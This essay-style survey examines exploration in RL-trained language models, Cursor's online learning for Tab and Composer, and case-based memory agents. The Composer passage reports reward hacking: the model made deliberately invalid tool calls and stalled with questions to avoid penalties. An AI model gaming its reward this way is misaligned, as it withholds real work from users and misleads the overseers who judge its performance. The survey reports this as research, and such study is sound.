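Developers can also encourage exploration by adding a bonus for unusual answers. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes methods that favor answers the model has rarely given before or that differ from others in the same batch. It reports that these methods reduced entropy collapse and improved accuracy.

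Suppose the bonus is 0.5/√n, where n is the number of times the model has given that final answer to the problem. In a group of eight wrong answers, seven repeat an answer given about 100 times and one is new. The bonuses are 0.05 and 0.5, and their mean across the group is about 0.11. The new answer therefore has an advantage of about 0.39 and becomes more likely, even though it is wrong. Without the bonus, all eight answers would receive the same reward, so subtracting the group mean would give the new answer no advantage.

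Such a bonus has the same purpose as the one that upper-confidence-bound algorithms give to rarely tried acts. But those algorithms can choose an act because it hasn't been tried, whereas this bonus rewards an answer only after the model produces it, so it can't directly help the model find a solution that never comes up. A bonus that is too large could also reward the model for many different wrong answers.

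Other methods are based on entropy. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) proposed one in *Reasoning with Exploration* because they believe most training methods lean too far toward exploitation. Cui and colleagues found that standard entropy bonuses didn't work well, so they restricted updates on the tokens that reduce entropy most, those with both a high probability and a high advantage. According to verl's *Recipe* documentation for this method, it outperformed GRPO by an average of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one. These accuracy gains don't establish whether the models kept or gained rare solutions.

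### Models updated from live use

In math training, the developers choose the problems and can ask the model for as many answers as they want. When a model learns from users instead, what it learns depends on what it shows them. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has published two accounts of this kind of training.

Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the training with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion has a payoff of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected payoff of a suggestion is

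0.75 p − 0.25 (1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so it's worth showing a suggestion only if p is above 25%. This is the same as giving acceptance a payoff of 1 and rejection 0 and setting a fixed aspiration level of 0.25. The payoffs Cursor actually uses are more complicated and also take the size of the suggestion into account.

A withheld suggestion, like a refused loan, produces no outcome to learn from. Suppose users would accept 30% of suggestions in some unusual programming language. In a sample of ten, there is a 38% chance that they accept two or fewer, which would make the suggestions seem not worth showing. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so such unlucky samples should matter little in common situations. They could matter more in rare ones, and the model also generalizes from one situation to another.

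The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions per request stayed roughly the same. The model therefore didn't raise its acceptance rate simply by withholding good suggestions along with bad ones. The totals aren't broken down by user or language, so some users may still have lost suggestions they would have accepted.

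Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain that such algorithms let the model behave randomly and then reinforce what works. They don't say how random the suggestions are, whether the model sometimes shows a suggestion it would normally withhold, or whether Cursor monitors entropy. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect data from it, so each update used data from recent behavior. Recent data keep the updates accurate for the model's current behavior, but they don't ensure that the model tries anything else.

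*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) described similar training for Composer, a model for larger programming tasks. Cursor could release a new version as often as every five hours. In a test on live users, the model's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

During training, Composer also learned two ways to avoid low payoffs. The model uses tool calls for tasks such as reading files. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, and the model began making such calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Valid attempts at those tasks often had negative payoffs, so training made them less likely, while invalid calls were not penalized. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. At another point, the model put off risky edits by asking users questions,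 because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the payoffs.

A disappointed case-based agent also turns to acts that have no record, but once it tries one, the result enters its memory. The language model, by contrast, kept favoring broken tool calls because its training data left out their results. Jackson and colleagues call this behavior reward hacking and rely on monitoring and user complaints to catch it. Those checks can reveal that the model has stopped making edits, but they are less likely to reveal a better way of working that the model has never tried, because users can't compare it with what they got.

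Cursor's accounts describe no deliberate exploration beyond the randomness of the model's choices. Other developers can study this kind of training more openly. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* adapts an open-source code editor so that a model learns from whether users accept its completions. A suggestion counts as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds or makes a different edit. A good suggestion therefore counts against the model if the user reads it too slowly, and a completion the model never shows leaves no record.

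## Language-model agents that consult their own past cases

Cursor's models learn when training changes their weights. Developers can also leave the weights fixed and give the program a growing file of its own past work. They usually call such a program an agent, meaning a language model that works through a task in steps, uses tools such as a web browser, and reads the result of each step before choosing the next.

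### From one task to the next

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Memento*, built an agent of this kind for research questions. After each question, the agent stores a case made up of the task, the plan it followed, and a payoff of 1 or 0 for a right or wrong answer. When a new question arrives, a text encoder turns it into a list of numbers, and a search finds the K stored tasks whose numbers are closest. A planning model reads those cases and writes a plan, a second model carries it out, and the agent stores the new case. The probability of plan a for task s with memory M is

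π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) p(a | s, c),

where the sum runs over the stored cases, μ is the probability of retrieving case c, and p is the probability that the model writes plan a after reading c.

These cases are almost exactly Gilboa and Schmeidler's triples, and the closeness of two tasks serves as the similarity function. But a case-based agent chooses by adding up the payoffs of each act, while the model here just reads a few cases and writes a plan.

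The model receives only the K closest cases, however similar the others are. Suppose K is 4, and the agent has four records in which method a had a payoff of 1 on nearly the same task, and a slightly less similar record in which method b had a payoff of 10. The model never receives b's record. Each further use of a on such tasks adds another close record, which pushes b's record further down the similarity ranking. Under the cumulative score with an aspiration level H of 0, b's one large payoff could have outweighed the four small ones.

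The agent also has no explicit aspiration level. The success label partly serves as one, but the task's designer set the standard, and the label doesn't distinguish a barely acceptable plan from an excellent one. Untried plans have no score, whereas a case-based agent scores them at zero and so tries something new when its past results are disappointing. The rule doesn't determine whether a language model that has read four failures will invent something new or write a fifth version of the same plan.

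### Copying errors along with successes

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents, using GPT-4o-mini in most experiments. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies network attacks. The more similar a new task was to a past task retrieved from memory, the more similar the agent's output was to the stored output. Similar tasks often have similar correct answers, so this alone doesn't prove that the agents copied. The table gives the success rates under four storage policies.

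| What the agent adds to its memory | Hospital records (2,392 tasks) | Driving (2,000) | Network attacks (1,200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that pass a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

On the hospital-records and driving tasks, storing every attempt was worse than storing nothing new. To test whether errors in the stored cases were responsible, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving agent with the same retrieved cases but replaced the stored paths with correct ones. Performance improved immediately. The gap between the two versions widened over time when the agent stored every attempt or relied on a language model to filter them, but gradually closed with the strict check. It widened because the agent was retrieving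 bad paths, producing similar ones, and storing those too.

The strict check stands in for a person who reviews every attempt, and few deployed agents have such a reviewer. It also removes every failure from memory. A method that works once in ten attempts then leaves one recorded success and no recorded failures, so the agent can't learn from its memory that the method usually fails.

### Deleting poor records

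One of Xiong and colleagues' deletion rules uses something close to an aspiration level. Once the agent has retrieved a stored case about five times, the rule averages the results of the tasks that used it and deletes the case if the average is no higher than a threshold. For hospital records and the strict check, the threshold was 0.7, well above the agent's overall accuracy.

With the strict check, this rule raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% on hospital records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. When a language model judged the results instead, the rule lowered accuracy on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%. Combining the rule with one that deletes rarely used records cut the hospital memory from 1,012 records to 248, and accuracy under the strict check was 42.9%.

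A case-based agent can return to an act that fell short of H, but not to a deleted record. A record that leads to success 80% of the time has a 26% chance of succeeding in no more than three of its first five uses, which puts its average at 0.6 or lower. If the rule is applied at that point, it permanently deletes the record because of an unlucky start, as in the hot stove effect. The damage is probably limited because the agent keeps adding new successful records, some of which resemble the deleted one.

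### Attempts, lessons and failures

In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an agent stores lessons instead of whole attempts. After each task, a language model judges whether the agent succeeded, and the agent writes down strategies from successes and warnings from failures. On shopping tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of realistic websites, the agent succeeded 39.0% of the time without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes only, and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures.

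Failures helped ReasoningBank because its format turned them into warnings. When Ouyang and colleagues added failures to an earlier system that stores reusable workflows, its success rate fell from 44.4% to 42.2%. ReasoningBank's judge was right only 72.7% of the time, but simulated judges with accuracies from 70% to 90% gave similar results. This is hard to reconcile with Xiong and colleagues' experiments, in which unreliable judges did damage. A vague lesson from a misjudged attempt may do less harm than a faulty answer that the agent can copy in full, though neither study tests this.

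Three systems extend this idea. *MemRL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attaches a running score to each memory. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses past payoffs to adjust the model's choice probabilities directly. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) keeps whole attempts but discards the advice the agent derives from them. All five systems below keep failures in some form.

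| System | What it keeps | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Task, plan and result | Average answer score of 80.4%, compared with 72.2% without case memory |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Short lessons | 48.8% of web tasks, compared with 40.5% without memory (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Summaries with running scores | 3.8 points above the best earlier memory system in tasks solved at least once |
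| Li and colleagues | Situation, act and later payoffs | About 47% of web tasks over five attempts, compared with 36% without learning |
| Wang and colleagues | Whole attempts and results | 59.9% average success, compared with 53.5% for retrieving attempts directly |

The tasks, models and comparisons differ, so these figures can't be used to rank the systems. When Zhou and colleagues ran their agent through the same data five times, most of the improvement across rounds did not depend on case memory. The version without it improved from 78.7% to 84.5%, while the two versions with it ended at 84.9% and 85.4%. A single retrieved case provided most of the benefit on another measure of answer quality, where the average was 59.9 with no cases, 63.6 with one, 64.5 with four and 63.9 with 32.

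Wang and colleagues explain why deleting a mistaken rule from an agent's memory may not get rid of it. The agent also stores the flawed attempts that the rule led to, and it may later derive the same rule from them. Their agent therefore writes fresh advice for each task and discards it afterward. In one comparison, storing the advice instead cut Llama 4 Scout's success rate on household tasks from 54.7% to 26.7%, slightly below the 29.3% of an agent without memory. The stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next dropped only from 96.0% to 92.7% on the same tasks.

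This shows that stored advice can hurt, but old errors may not have caused all of the loss. Wang and colleagues' evidence that errors reappear in new rules is correlational, and they acknowledge that discarding the advice doesn't remove its influence on the stored attempts.

### A value for what the agent hasn't tried

MemRL first filters memories by similarity, then ranks them by a mixture of similarity and a running score Q. After a task with payoff r, it updates the score of each retrieved memory to Q + α(r − Q). Memories left out of the prompt are not updated, so an underrated memory can remain underrated, like an act that a greedy agent has abandoned.

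Zhang and colleagues describe the similarity term as exploration, but neglecting a memory doesn't make it more similar to the task. The constant step size α can bring a neglected memory back because it keeps the scores changing. With α = 0.3, two failures in a row lower a favored memory's score from 0.6 to 0.29, enough for an equally similar memory with a score of 0.35 to replace it.

Li and colleagues' system, JitRL, comes closer to scoring acts the way the theory does. It retrieves past cases from similar situations. For each act on a short list of candidates, it averages the later payoffs from the retrieved cases in which the agent took that act. It then subtracts V, the average over all the retrieved cases, multiplies the difference by a constant β and adds the result to the language model's own score for the act. The choice probabilities are a softmax of these totals.

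Subtracting V from every score doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so V doesn't work as an aspiration level there, although it resembles a realistic one. The value the system gives an untried act has a larger effect. With some probability, that value is slightly more than V, with a bonus that shrinks as the number of retrieved cases grows. Otherwise it is zero, which makes the untried act look poor if similar situations had an average payoff of 0.6 and good if the average was −0.6. Zero therefore works as a fixed aspiration level, and how much the agent searches depends partly on whether the language model that scores its steps gives bad ones negative payoffs.

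The model's original preferences also persist. Li and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the choice probabilities converge to a compromise between those preferences and the true payoffs. Suppose β is 5 and the model initially chooses the better of two acts with a probability of 1%. If that act's payoff is 0.4 higher, its probability rises only to about 7%, even with perfect payoff estimates.

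Wang and colleagues' agent has a more systematic way to explore. For each task it chooses among four ways of using its memory: reading past attempts directly, or first deriving action patterns, a strategy or warnings from them. It scores each way by a similarity-weighted average of past payoffs, with more weight on recent ones, plus

0.5 √(ln N / n),

where N is the number of retrieved outcomes (at most ten) and n is how many of them used that way. With N = 10, a way that failed in its only trial scores 0.76. One that succeeded in three of seven trials scores 0.43 + 0.29 = 0.72, so the agent gives the first another chance. It also picks at random 10% of the time. All this exploration is over ways of using memory, however, and the language model still decides how to carry out the task.

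### Exploring within a single prompt

Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024) ran a simpler test in *Can large language models explore in-context?*, removing the retrieval step by putting the whole history of a bandit problem into the prompt. Robust exploration was rare, according to the summary in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026).

*Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) also found that models did poorly without help and better when the prompt included summary statistics, such as each act's number of trials and average payoff. The models could pick a good act from past data in small problems but got worse as the problems grew. Reasoning models, which write out their working before answering, outperformed the others.

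The same study found that language models can help with one part of exploration, suggesting acts to try when there are too many to list. A model proposed a few promising acts, and an ordinary bandit algorithm tested them. This worked far better than a baseline without a language model. Case-based theory has no comparable step because it takes the list of acts as given.

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits* tested models on two problems, each a choice between two acts. In the first, both acts succeeded 25% of the time. In the second, one succeeded 75% of the time and the other 25%. In both problems the models learned slowly, chose almost deterministically and explored too little. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) adds that raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, mostly changed how the behavior looked. Because both acts in the first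 problem were equally good, sticking with one there shows a habit more than a loss in performance.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found almost the opposite problem in current frontier models, which overreacted to new data points in the prompt. The failure disappeared when the researchers removed the history. A workable alternative is to turn the model's background knowledge into a numerical score and let a statistical method choose. The study attributes the failure to a lack of competence rather than a lack of intent to explore. Its evidence is limited to small budgets and combinatorial search spaces.

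Slow learning and overreaction need different remedies, so a general instruction to explore more may not be enough. According to *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Nie and colleagues found in a 2025 benchmark that models improved with explicit algorithmic support and also with training. Arumugam and Griffiths had more success by making a model carry out an algorithm related to Thompson sampling than by using a prompt alone. Park and colleagues still found systematic inefficiencies in 2026.

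### Telling a retrieval failure from a bad choice

An agent with a memory may keep using a poor method because the prompt doesn't include a better one, or because the model doesn't use the information it has. The bandit tests gave the model the full history, which suggests that the problem is the model's own choice rule rather than retrieval. In Xiong and colleagues' test with corrected paths, the retrieved cases and the model stayed the same, so the results point to the contents of the memory.

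A developer could separate the causes in a single agent by comparing its choices with those of a simple formula, such as the average score:

- If the formula picks the better method from the same retrieved cases, the model's choice rule is at fault.
- If the formula picks it only when it can use the entire memory, retrieval is at fault.
- If the formula fails even with the entire memory, the agent may never have collected the evidence. Better retrieval can't fix that.

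This comparison should start from a saved copy of the memory. Otherwise each choice changes what the agent stores, and a bad choice causes retrieval problems later. The comparison also requires someone to group the agent's free-form plans into methods, which is easy in a bandit problem but can be difficult in web research.

The measures used can make the causes even harder to tell apart. *Semantic Bandits* (2026), which reports that the meanings of the options bias a model's exploration, measures how many acts the model tries, how often it switches and how much regret it accumulates. A model that repeats an act out of habit can score the same on all three as one that favors the act because of its name.

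### Isolating the aspiration level

None of the memory experiments above isolates the effect of an aspiration level. Xiong and colleagues set the deletion threshold for hospital records at 0.7 with the strict check and 0.3 with the language-model judge, so the threshold changed along with the method of evaluation.

A cleaner experiment could use three acts that succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The prompt would list the number of trials and successes for each act, to keep retrieval and arithmetic from confounding the results. Each run would have a target success rate of 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, or no target. If the model behaved like an agent that uses the cumulative score, it would settle on one of the two better acts with a target of 0.4 and on the best act with a target of 0.6. With a target of 0.8, it would keep switching and choose the three acts about 13%, 22% and 65% of the time.

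A model given a target of 0.6 may also infer that some act can reach it. The researchers should therefore state in the prompt that the target was drawn at random and carries no information about the acts. They could also show the model identical histories with different targets and compare only its next choice, which would separate the direct effect of H from the effect of having collected different evidence.

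Testing Gilboa and Schmeidler's occasional increases in the aspiration level would require one more control. In one group of runs, the aspiration level would rise above the best average so far at certain times and then fall back. In the control group, the model would instead make the same number of random choices at those times. If both groups escaped lock-in equally often, the benefit would come from trying other acts, not from raising the aspiration level. Because lock-in depends on luck, each group would need many runs. With 100 runs per group, a drop in lock-in from 30% to 15% would be about 2.6 times its standard error.

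Parts of this design already exist. Shinriki and colleagues varied the aspiration level in their bandit simulations, but their agents were simple algorithms. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) compares a prompt that states only a broad goal with one that tells the model to explore, in settings with three and five acts. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies the aspiration level of a language model.
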